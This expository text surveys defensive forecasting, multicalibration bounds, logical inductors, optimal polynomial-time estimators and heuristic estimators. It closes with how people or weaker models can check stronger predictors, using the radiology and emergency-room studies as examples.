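The forecaster announces 0.5. An opponent could make the bettor richer if the forecast were 0.3 or 0.7, but not at 0.5.

We can measure the effect over time by adding up the products of errors for all pairs of days, including each day paired with itself, using the same weights. A new day adds 2·S(p)·(y − p) + (y − p)² to this total. The first term is never positive and the second is at most 1, so after T days the total is at most T. For any threshold, we can also sum the errors on days with forecasts above it, do the same for days with forecasts below it, and add the squares of the two sums. With these weights, the average of this quantity over all thresholds from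 0 to 1 is exactly the total. After a million days, the errors on either side of a typical threshold therefore add up to at most about 1,000, or 0.1% of the number of days.

This doesn't contradict Oakes and Dawid, because the forecasts can still fail at a particular threshold. Vovk and colleagues show that against the Oakes–Dawid opponent, forecasts made by their method approach 0.5. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is slightly below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so a test with a sharp threshold at 0.5 would show large errors. Continuous tests can't detect this, and neither can an observer who sees the forecasts with limited precision. Passing tests with sharp thresholds requires randomization, but *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Sham Kakade and Foster with noticing that very little randomization is enough for some calibration results. It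 also traces the continuous method back to Leonid Levin.

A weak test can lead to absurd forecasts. If the bettor only checks whether the forecasts are right on average, S doesn't depend on p. The forecaster then says 100% whenever it has rained more often than forecast so far, and 0% whenever it has rained less often. The errors never add up to more than 1 in either direction, but nobody could use these forecasts. Stronger tests give more sensible results. Vovk and colleagues tried their method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the frequency of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, though they stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way up.

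The weights can also depend on the case, so that past errors in similar cases count more. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys the resulting algorithms and shows that they can achieve many kinds of calibration. It describes the approach as making predictions by correcting past mistakes.

### How quickly calibration errors can shrink

The usual measure of online calibration error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual number of rainy days for each forecast value, added up over all forecast values. Hart's argument gives a total error of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million days. This was the best known rate for decades. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), researchers recently improved it to T^(2/3−ε) for some extremely small ε > 0, and proved that no method can do better than about T^0.544,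 or roughly 1,800 for a million days.

For online multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group, the paper proves that T^(2/3) cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The proof needs only three groups if membership may depend on the forecast. Each day's case includes the true probability of rain, which runs through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4. The first group contains the days when the forecast is clearly above that probability, the second contains the days when it is clearly below, and the third contains all other days.

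With a million days, there are about 100 probabilities, each occurring on about 10,000 days. The forecaster in this example knows the true probabilities, but even if it announces them honestly, chance alone makes the number of rainy days at each value differ from its expectation by around 50, so the total error is several thousand. In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can sometimes reduce such an error by deliberately announcing a wrong probability, so that a new error cancels an old one. The first two groups detect this if it happens often.

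If groups may depend only on the case, a fixed number of them doesn't change the rate, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each combination of groups. But if the number of groups grows like the cube of log(T), the T^(2/3) bound applies again, up to logarithmic factors.

The average error can shrink faster under a weaker measure of error. The defensive method above keeps the total error at around √T because its tests change gradually with the forecast and because positive and negative errors at different forecast values can cancel. Bringing the average error down to 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 days instead of a million, ignoring constants.

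### Forecasting more than one number

Farina and Perdomo extend this faster rate from forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes to forecasts of whole distributions. In one example, the forecaster announces each day a joint distribution for the rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check the average rainfall in each state and how rainfall in each pair of states varies together, since a storm that hits Massachusetts is likely to hit Rhode Island too. The tests can weight the days by any linear function of the available measurements.

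The distributions that keep the gap on these tests small are very different from real weather, because each one allows only 51 rainfall patterns for the whole country. Those patterns are enough to match the averages and pairwise relations. But on almost every day the real rainfall would match none of the 51 exactly, so a test that checked for an exact match would distinguish the real weather from the forecast.

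The forecaster can also predict text. It announces probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the tests use a numerical summary of the preceding text, such as one computed by a fixed neural network. For summaries and tests of size 1, the average gap after T tokens is guaranteed to be at most 4/√T, or 0.004 after a million tokens, no matter who writes the text.

The last example is a physical system whose hidden state changes by a fixed linear rule, with disturbances that an opponent may choose. The forecaster sees only a few recent measurements. The distributions it predicts match the real measurements on the same kinds of tests, even if the hidden state has infinitely many dimensions. Farina and Perdomo note that the method never learns the rule.

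## What can polynomial-time traders enforce on beliefs about mathematics?

The forecasters so far predicted events that had not happened yet, but people also need probabilities for claims whose truth is already fixed. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829 and bets, at odds of 10 to 1, that the number is composite. Most people can't factor a seven-digit number in their heads, but they can estimate the chance that it is prime. About one in ln(N) of the integers near N is prime, which is 6% here. This number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to somewhere between 20% and 25%. Betting against the friend is profitable on average if the chance is above 1 in 11, so it is a good bet, even though it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28,099.

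Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a number. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who obeys the rule must then be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

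The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact the reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. The paper's own theory, logical induction, guarantees only that bookmakers with limited computing time can't win an unlimited amount from the reasoner.

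### Prices, traders and exploitation

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and traders may buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability. A slow theorem prover also publishes a growing list of theorems, which on day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

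A *trader* is a program that writes down a strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including today's. This function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't make the trade jump.

The prover will never settle some sentences, so we can't measure a trader's wealth by waiting for every share to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value the trader's cash and shares in every *plausible world*. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with the theorems the prover has published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above.

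Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader exploits the prices, because it has put at most $50 at risk and every share it buys earns 50 cents. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but don't settle either. Ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, cost $5 in total. Once the prover publishes the theorem that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

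A computable sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader exploits it, and is then called a *logical inductor*. The traders are the tests. As with the bettors in earlier sections, a trader who buys w shares at price p gains w·(y − p), where y is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

The strategies have to be continuous because today's prices depend on the trades, which depend on today's prices. Any formal language that can describe the pricing algorithm can express the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders could buy this sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, they would profit at any price, just as the Oakes–Dawid opponent could refute any forecast. But a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another makes no trade at some price in between.

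The polynomial time limit on traders is a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit gives less capable inductors that run faster. Traders with more time than the limit allows may well exploit the prices, for example by computing a digit of π while the price of the correct answer is still low. Memory limits have the same effect in the markets that Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola study, which can be efficient for traders who remember m price changes but not for traders who remember m + 1. They also model markets in which trades move prices. In these markets, traders who follow the best strategy for memory m can create new opportunities for traders with longer memories.

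### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute a logical inductor for any theorem prover. Each day, the algorithm combines the traders into a single firm and then finds prices at which the firm gains almost nothing.

1. *Give every trader a budget.* For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader that can lose at most $b. It scales down any trade that could take the copy's losses beyond $b in some plausible world, and stops the copy for good once its budget has run out. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so a large enough budget never interferes with it.
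2. *Combine the copies.* The firm makes the trades of all copies at once, giving weight 2^−(k+b) to the copy of trader k with budget b. Trader k joins on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. The most the firm can ever lose is the sum of b·2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2. If the gains of any copy have no upper limit, neither do the firm's.
3. *Find prices that leave the firm nothing to gain.* Let T(V, φ) be the number of shares of sentence φ that the firm would buy at prices V. The algorithm considers the adjustment

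new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V, φ))),

which raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. The firm trades finitely many sentences, and the adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n.

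Over all days, the firm gains less than $1 in every world, so it does not exploit the prices. If any trader exploited them, the firm would too, so no trader does. The construction of a random sequence against a mixture of gamblers used the same kind of weights, but its algorithm could choose the outcomes. Since mathematics determines the outcomes here, the algorithm chooses the prices instead, much as in defensive forecasting.

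For example, suppose the firm contains only the $1 copies of the first two traders, with weights 1/4 and 1/8. At price p, the first buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence and the second buys 0.5 − p, where a negative number means selling. The firm's total trade is (0.8 − p)/4 + (0.5 − p)/8, which is zero at p = 0.7. There the first trader buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.2, and the weighted trades cancel. If the sentence turns out to be true, the second trader loses 0.2 × 0.3 = $0.06. If this happens with sentence after sentence, the second trader's $1 budget runs out at the 17th loss, and from then on the first trader alone sets the price, at 0.8.

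A trader in this scheme doesn't need to evaluate every sentence. One trader might only check whether a sentence and its double negation have the same price and, if they don't, buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The prices then reflect this rule and any patterns the other traders detect.

### The far digits of π

One example is a list of sentences whose nth member is "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With its usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is so large that even the number of its digits is too long to write out. The sentences are short, but the prover needs an enormous amount of time to settle them.

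A reasonable price for each sentence is 10 cents until someone has computed the digit. The theorem that guarantees this price assumes that the digits look random to the traders. This means that the weighted share of true sentences tends to 1/10 under every rule that a trader could use to give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, provided the weights add up to infinity. This condition is close to von Mises's definition of a collective, with weights in place of selection rules. Nobody has proved that the digits of π satisfy it. If they do, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents.

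To see why, suppose the price is at most 8 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader can then buy up to one share when the price is 8 cents or less, nothing when it is 9 cents or more, and a proportional fraction in between. The amounts it buys are weights of the kind described above, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay $1. The trader pays less than 9 cents a share and gets back 10 cents on average.

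The trader also has to limit its risk. It could buy a million shares before the prover settles the first one, and a world in which all million sentences are false would still be plausible. So it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Each day it spends a limited number of steps checking what the prover has settled. It may find a result long after publication, but it always finds it eventually, and then it waits for the next low price. Since low prices keep recurring, it buys infinitely many shares, and its gains grow without limit. If the price were at least 12 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

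The conclusion is weak for any particular day, because the trader may have to wait far longer than the age of the universe between purchases, and the price can stay wrong in the meantime.

### Patterns that nobody has proved

If every sentence on a list is provable, the weighted share of true sentences is 1 under any weights. By the same theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to 1, provided that a program can write down the sentences in polynomial time. This holds however long the proofs are.

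Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general, so a prover has to run the program on each input. If the nth run takes 10^n days, the prover confirms the nth output long after day n. A logical inductor still gives a probability near 1 to the nth claim, "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", by day n for all large enough n. The separate prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also add up to nearly 1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting.

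The price of each sentence converges over time. If it kept moving up and down by a noticeable amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the ways to complete the axioms without contradiction.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price tended to 0. A trader could then buy one share at no more than 50 cents, another at no more than 25, another at no more than 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without bound. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the trader's wealth would also grow without bound, so it would exploit the prices even though no share ever paid out.

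The consistency of Peano arithmetic is such a sentence, assuming the axioms are consistent, because Gödel showed that they then can't prove their own consistency. Its price therefore does not tend to 1. But for any computable function f, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows.

### Calibration and trust in later prices

When a logical inductor prices the nth sentence of a list on day n, about 80% of the sentences it prices near 80% are true in the long run, provided that this share converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list for which the share doesn't converge. Its sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all sentences in a block state that the same distant digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should price each sentence at 50%. But each new block makes up about 90% of the list so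 far. If the digit for the latest block is even, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if it is odd, at most about 10% are. The share keeps moving between these extremes, and the reasoner looks calibrated only when the share passes near 50%.

The swings disappear when feedback arrives in time. Take weights w that depend continuously on the prices, as a trader's purchases do. If a sentence gets positive weight only after enough time has passed to work out the earlier ones with positive weight, the average error

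( w₁(p₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − yₙ) ) / ( w₁ + … + wₙ )

tends to 0, where pₙ is the price of the nth sentence on day n and yₙ is its truth value. This is the average error that multiaccuracy also controls, but taken along a single list of sentences instead of over a population.

Logical inductors can also price sentences about their own prices. For each day n, one such sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Its price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no trader can exploit the difference between just below and just above. The forecasts in the earlier defensive forecasting example approached 0.5 against the Oakes–Dawid opponent for the same reason.

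The same methods apply to the reasoner's beliefs about its own later prices. In the limit, today's price for the nth sentence equals today's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. If the reasoner expected the price to rise tomorrow but didn't raise it now, traders could profit by buying today. *Self-trust* is a stronger property. Roughly, today's conditional probability for the sentence, given that its later price will be above 95%, is at least 95%, even if the sentence looks unlikely today.

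Self-trust must not hold when the condition is a sharp threshold on the later price. The sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents" is false if tomorrow's price is 50 cents or more, so its probability today, given that condition, should be 0, not 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price crosses the threshold.

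### No deadline and no fast algorithm

All these theorems describe what happens in the limit, and no general method can tell us when the prices become good. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof. The other looks for an ε and a day, later than the one computed for that ε, on which the price is 1 − ε or less, which would show that no proof exists. If the sentence isn't provable, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for some ε. One of the searches would therefore always finish. But no algorithm can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so no such program exists.

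The algorithm is also extremely slow. To find the day's prices, it tries candidate prices one by one, and for each it checks the firm's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades. With 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

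A cleverer algorithm could be faster, but no logical inductor for such axioms can compute its prices in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could also compute today's price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" before writing its strategy. That price determines whether the sentence is true, so the trader could write in a fixed order to buy or sell accordingly, and a fixed order counts as a continuous strategy. The price would be close to 50 cents, so the trader would gain about 50 cents each time. A logical inductor must therefore use more time than any of its traders, so it is a predictor much stronger than its tests.

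The algorithm also has no mechanism for selecting which questions to work on. Someone interested only in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct its computation toward related questions. Garrabrant and colleagues compare its role to that of Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which can't be computed but has inspired practical methods. They leave open whether similar methods with a small set of fast traders would work well in some limited field.

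### Estimators that no efficient program can improve

Kosoy's theory deals with families of questions instead of single sentences. It starts with a yes-or-no question about strings, such as "is this number prime?", and a probability distribution over strings of each size. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a polynomial-time program whose mean squared error is no larger than that of any other polynomial-time program, up to a tolerance that shrinks as the strings get longer.

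A closely related definition uses the errors directly. For every polynomial-time function S with bounded values,

| E[ S(x)·(P(x) − y) ] |

must be small, where y is the true answer for x. This is multiaccuracy with all efficient functions in place of a list of groups. Kosoy proves that the two definitions nearly coincide, with some conditions on the resources allowed. As in the argument about trained networks, a correlation of c with some S leaves room to lower the squared error by at least c², so an estimator whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible can have a correlation of at most 0.01 with any such function.

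Because P is itself efficient, S can compute the estimate P(x), so the definition, like multicalibration, covers tests that use the prediction as well as tests of group membership. Kosoy shows, for example, that if strings with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 are common enough, the share of them with answer "yes" is close to that range. The estimates also behave like probabilities in other ways. For example, the sum of the estimators for two mutually exclusive events is an optimal estimator for the event that either one occurs.

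An optimal estimator can still be far from the truth. If one-way functions exist, the constant 1/2 is optimal for some questions, because the answer is a hard-core bit of the input, which no efficient program can guess noticeably better than chance. Proving that an estimator is optimal generally requires proving that no other efficient program beats it, which complexity theorists rarely know how to do.

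An optimal estimator may also fail to exist. It has to withstand all polynomial-time programs while running in polynomial time itself, and for any time limit n^c there might be a better program that needs n^(c+1). Kosoy handles this by setting the error tolerance high enough that a polynomial increase in running time never lowers the error by more than the tolerance. Every question then has an optimal estimator if the program may read a short string of advice for each input size, which names the best short program.

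Without advice, optimal estimators exist when one can efficiently generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. For example, one can multiply two random primes to get a number with known factors. The estimator generates many such question-answer pairs, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error.

These estimators give probabilities to questions drawn from a distribution, not to a single statement on its own. Kosoy finds it much less clear that a probability is meaningful for a statement such as "there are no odd perfect numbers". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) A bet on that statement might never be settled, whereas a bet on whether 7614829 is prime will be. Logical inductors give probabilities to both statements, but their guarantees do not cover how good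 those probabilities are on a given day.

### Estimates that depend on arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has studied a third approach. In 2022, Paul Christiano and others proposed looking for a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm G that reads a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and outputs an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it doesn't search for arguments, and its estimate is only as good as the arguments it receives. It treats the parts of an expression as independent until an argument shows that they are related.

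*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any arguments, the estimator assigns each digit the average value of 4.5, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

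The 2024 paper adds the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version, *iterated estimation*, is that for any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, the current estimate is 90, so the estimator's expectation of its estimate after reading the first proof should also be 90. Logical inductors have the corresponding property that, in the limit, their prices today match today's expectation of later prices. Another version, *error orthogonality*, also requires the estimator to find no correlation between its errors and its estimates of other quantities. If it found one, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the other estimate.

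Both conditions depend on what G estimates about itself, and Christiano and colleagues see a loophole in this. An estimator could recognize expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and give them whatever value the rule requires, without being any good at estimating. They therefore also study a condition that doesn't rely on G's opinion of itself. Let the expressions Y come from a known distribution, and let X be some quantity that might predict the errors. An estimator f is *X-accurate* if

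E[ (Y − f(Y))·X ] = 0.

This is the multiaccuracy condition for a test with weight X, except that Y can be any number and the tolerance is zero. If X is always 1, the estimates must be right on average. If X is the estimate itself, the errors must be uncorrelated with the estimates, which calibration also guarantees.

The zero tolerance makes a large difference. Multiaccuracy on a short list of groups takes only a modest number of updates, because the algorithm may stop once every error is small. Christiano and colleagues show that, for the average product of several random quantities with a joint normal distribution, computing an exactly accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for a small collection of simple predictors X. This means it is at least as hard as counting all solutions of any problem in NP. If small correlations are allowed, they find efficient estimators under some assumptions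 about the predictors, but leave the general case open. For estimating the permanent of a matrix, they get exact accuracy for three predictors by linear regression, because the errors of a regression are always uncorrelated with the variables it uses.

The three approaches also differ in where their estimates come from. A multiaccurate predictor uses recorded outcomes, and a logical inductor uses theorems as the prover outputs them. A heuristic estimator is supposed to derive its estimate from the arguments alone, but nobody has constructed one that meets all the conditions for expressions in general.

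### From prices to choices

A sentence's price estimates how likely it is to be true, but doesn't determine what a reasoner should do. The traders' market also has an advantage over decision-makers, because the prover publishes the same theorems whatever anyone buys. A decision-maker usually sees only the result of the option they chose, like the lender who charged every borrower the high rate.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer have developed a version of the theory for this situation, called bounded inductive rationality. An agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and states the reward it expects. Hypotheses take the place of traders. They are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent's expectations must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the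 agent expects, the agent must also test it by repeatedly following its advice, and may disregard it only if the rewards fall short of the promises.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between 8 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. If none of the hypotheses can predict the digits better than chance, the agent learns to value the ticket at 10 cents and takes it. If the sure payment is 15 cents, it learns to take the payment. The agent tests a hypothesis that values the ticket at 50 cents, but the tickets pay about 10 cents on average, so the agent may then ignore that hypothesis.

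## What follows when the testers are people or weaker models?

The guarantees in the theories above cover a class of tests chosen in advance. No such class is defined for an *overseer*, meaning a person or weaker model that checks a stronger predictor's output. A doctor who reviews risk scores, for example, is not a circuit of size s, and nobody can list all the rules she might use. The guarantees apply to her only if we can name a class that contains every test she might use.

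### People as a class of tests

A checker who looks at one case at a time follows some rule that gives each case a weight w. The guarantee applies if that rule is in the class, even if we don't know which rule it is. It still applies if a tired checker overlooks cases at random, because she is following a mixture of rules, and a mixture never has a larger advantage than the best rule in it. The guarantee holds for every rule in the class at once, so it also covers a checker who changes her rule as she learns, or who chooses it after studying the predictions, as long as the class contains the rules she uses. But choosing rules after seeing the data can make her evidence unreliable. If she tries 1,000 rules on the same data and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, she should expect about 50.

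A checker with a computer can apply rules that nobody could work out by hand, so the class of tests has to grow with her tools. If she examines the patient herself, her rule uses facts that are not in the record, so no class of tests that read only the record contains it, however much computing power we allow.

An informal alternative is to sort people and institutions into "observer classes" by how much evidence they can collect, store, communicate and check. On this view, a claim is out of reach for an observer class if checking it takes more resources than the class has. Two theories are indistinguishable to the class if the evidence that would separate them takes more resources than the class has. Unlike circuit size, this approach accounts for the number of samples a test needs, since a fast test that needs a hundred million samples is useless to someone who can collect only a thousand.

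But a budget does not determine a class of tests. In the XOR example, a person who sees only a and a person who sees only b have the same capacity, and neither can find a flaw in the constant prediction 1/2. If they share what they see, they find it immediately. Checking an answer can also take far less work than finding or explaining it, as with the prime factors of a large number. The observer-class view would matter most if AI systems kept getting better while the work needed to check them grew faster than people's capacity to do it. Whether this will happen is an empirical question.

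### Physicians and cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from a class F of algorithms instead of a class of people. They look for groups of cases that no algorithm in F can tell apart, and then ask whether experts can. A group S is *α-indistinguishable* for F if, for every f in F,

| Cov(f(x), y) | ≤ α

within S. The covariance, Cov, is positive if f(x) tends to be higher when the outcome is 1, and negative if it tends to be lower. Multicalibration algorithms can divide a population into groups of this kind.

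Suppose half the cases in such a group have outcome 1, and an expert says "yes" for 70% of the cases with outcome 1 and 30% of those with outcome 0. Predicting 1/2 for every case gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and no algorithm in F can improve on this by more than 2α. But predicting 0.7 when the expert says "yes" and 0.3 otherwise lowers the error to 0.21. In general, if y is the outcome and ŷ is the expert's prediction, the best linear prediction of y from ŷ has an error at least 4·Cov(y, ŷ)² below that of the best algorithm in F, up to a slack of 2α.

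The proof starts from the fact that every f in F has mean squared error at least Var(y) − 2·Cov(f, y), where Var is the variance, and therefore at least Var(y) − 2α. The fitted line has error Var(y) − Cov(y, ŷ)²/Var(ŷ), and Var(ŷ) is at most 1/4 because ŷ lies between 0 and 1.

Alur and colleagues also give a test of whether the expert knows something that the algorithms don't capture. Suppose F contains only yes-or-no algorithms and, in each group, one of them accounts for everything the expert's prediction reveals about the outcome. Then Cov(y, ŷ) is at most √(α/2) in absolute value. For α = 0.005 this limit is 0.05, which the expert in the example exceeds with a covariance of 0.1.

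What we can conclude from such a result depends on F. If F contains the models a hospital could install, the expert may have information outside the record or just a better rule. If F contains every rule she could compute from the record, she must have information outside it.

The main experiment concerns atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. F consists of eight algorithms from a public competition, trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists labelled another 500 X-rays. The majority vote of five counted as the truth, and the other three were the experts compared with the algorithms. Over all 500 X-rays, the experts and the algorithms did about equally well. All eight algorithms predicted "yes" for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). The error rates that Alur and colleagues report for this group correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without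 it.

| | "Yes" when present (of 106) | "No" when absent (of 42) | Right answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

All three radiologists' answers correlated better with the truth than the algorithms' did. This correlation, the study's measure, is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. The radiologists did not give noticeably more right answers, and radiologist 2 gave fewer, but their answers are more informative. The condition is absent in 28% of all 148 patients and in 51% of those for whom radiologist 1 said "no".

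The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so this result doesn't show that they had information from outside the record. They applied some rule that none of the eight algorithms matched. Other radiologists' opinions were treated as the truth, so a mistake that most radiologists make would count as a right answer.

In a second experiment, people saw photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded, while the algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people. A predictor built to be multicalibrated for all decision trees of depth up to five was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of human guessers was right 67.3%. But people's guesses were still correlated with the outcomes within each of the predictor's level sets, so a checker can improve a predictor that is more accurate than the checker is.

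### The emergency room

Emergency room physicians examine patients in person, so they are likely to know things that are not in the record. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 patients who came to hospital with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The standard risk score for such patients combines nine items, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. The study treats a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of outcome 1, which means that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

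Physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had outcome 1. They admitted 99% of these serious cases and sent home 24% of the other patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 98% of the serious cases and sending home 33% of the other patients.

The most direct test compares patients with identical records, because no algorithm that uses only the nine items can tell them apart. But 2,893 of the patients had 669 different records, and most records belonged to too few patients to show for whom a physician's judgement helps. Alur and colleagues therefore used a weaker class, decision trees of depth up to three, and trained a predictor that sorts patients into seven groups within which these trees should add little predictive power. When they tested the physicians on the remaining 724 patients, the decisions to admit were still correlated with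 the outcomes within these groups.

Adding the physicians' decisions lowered the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference is not statistically significant. The groups are more useful for deciding when to ask a physician. One policy refers only one group of patients to physicians and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of the patients who don't need to stay, compared with 77.0% for the physicians, but it catches only 97.4% of serious cases, below the 99% minimum in guidelines. A more cautious policy automatically admits the highest-risk group, which contains 7.6% of patients. The physicians admitted everyone in that group, so the policy makes the same decisions they did.

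Admission might itself affect whether a patient has an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Many physicians decide when to follow a risk score. One might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that if the class of tests includes each physician's rule for when to follow the score, a single predictor can be nearly optimal for every physician on the patients for whom that physician follows it. The allowed error is inversely proportional to the share of cases in which the physician follows the score.

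### Forecasting another model's errors

A weaker model can check a stronger one by forecasting how wrong it will be. Engineers use such forecasts to decide when a model should decline to answer or pass a question to a better model. A predictor already provides its own forecast, because if p is the true probability, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove that another model can beat this forecast only if the predictor violates multicalibration. For squared error, the reason is the identity

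(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The first term on the right is the predictor's own forecast. To do better, the other model has to forecast some of the second term, which requires finding a pattern in the errors y − p. Let d(x) be the difference between the two forecasts of the loss. If the other model's forecasts have a mean squared error that is lower by A, then

E[ d(x)·(1 − 2p(x))·(y − p(x)) ] ≥ A/2,

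so d(x)·(1 − 2p(x)) is the weight of a test that the predictor fails. Conversely, if some d with values between −1 and 1 makes the left-hand side equal to β > 0, one can use it to forecast the loss better than the predictor does, by at least β².

The four-cell predictor from earlier always answers 0.3 or 0.7, and differs from the true probability by 0.2 in every case. Its own forecast of its squared error is 0.21 everywhere, but the actual average is 0.29 in the group S, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.13 outside it. A model given only whether a case is in S can forecast 0.29 or 0.13, which lowers the mean squared error of the forecasts by 0.08² = 0.0064, even though the predictor passes the multiaccuracy test on S.

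This method cannot detect a poor prediction when p = 1/2, because the squared error is then 1/4 whatever the outcome. In the XOR example, nobody can improve on the constant predictor's forecast of its own loss, even though anyone who reads both bits can predict every outcome. Gollakota and colleagues suggest combining several loss functions that have this problem at different values of p.

They also tested the theory on two datasets, one about credit defaults with 13 subgroups and one about bank marketing with 15. Models that forecast the loss had a larger advantage when the original predictor was less multicalibrated. These models had hardly any advantage over predictors that were already well calibrated, such as logistic regressions and random forests.

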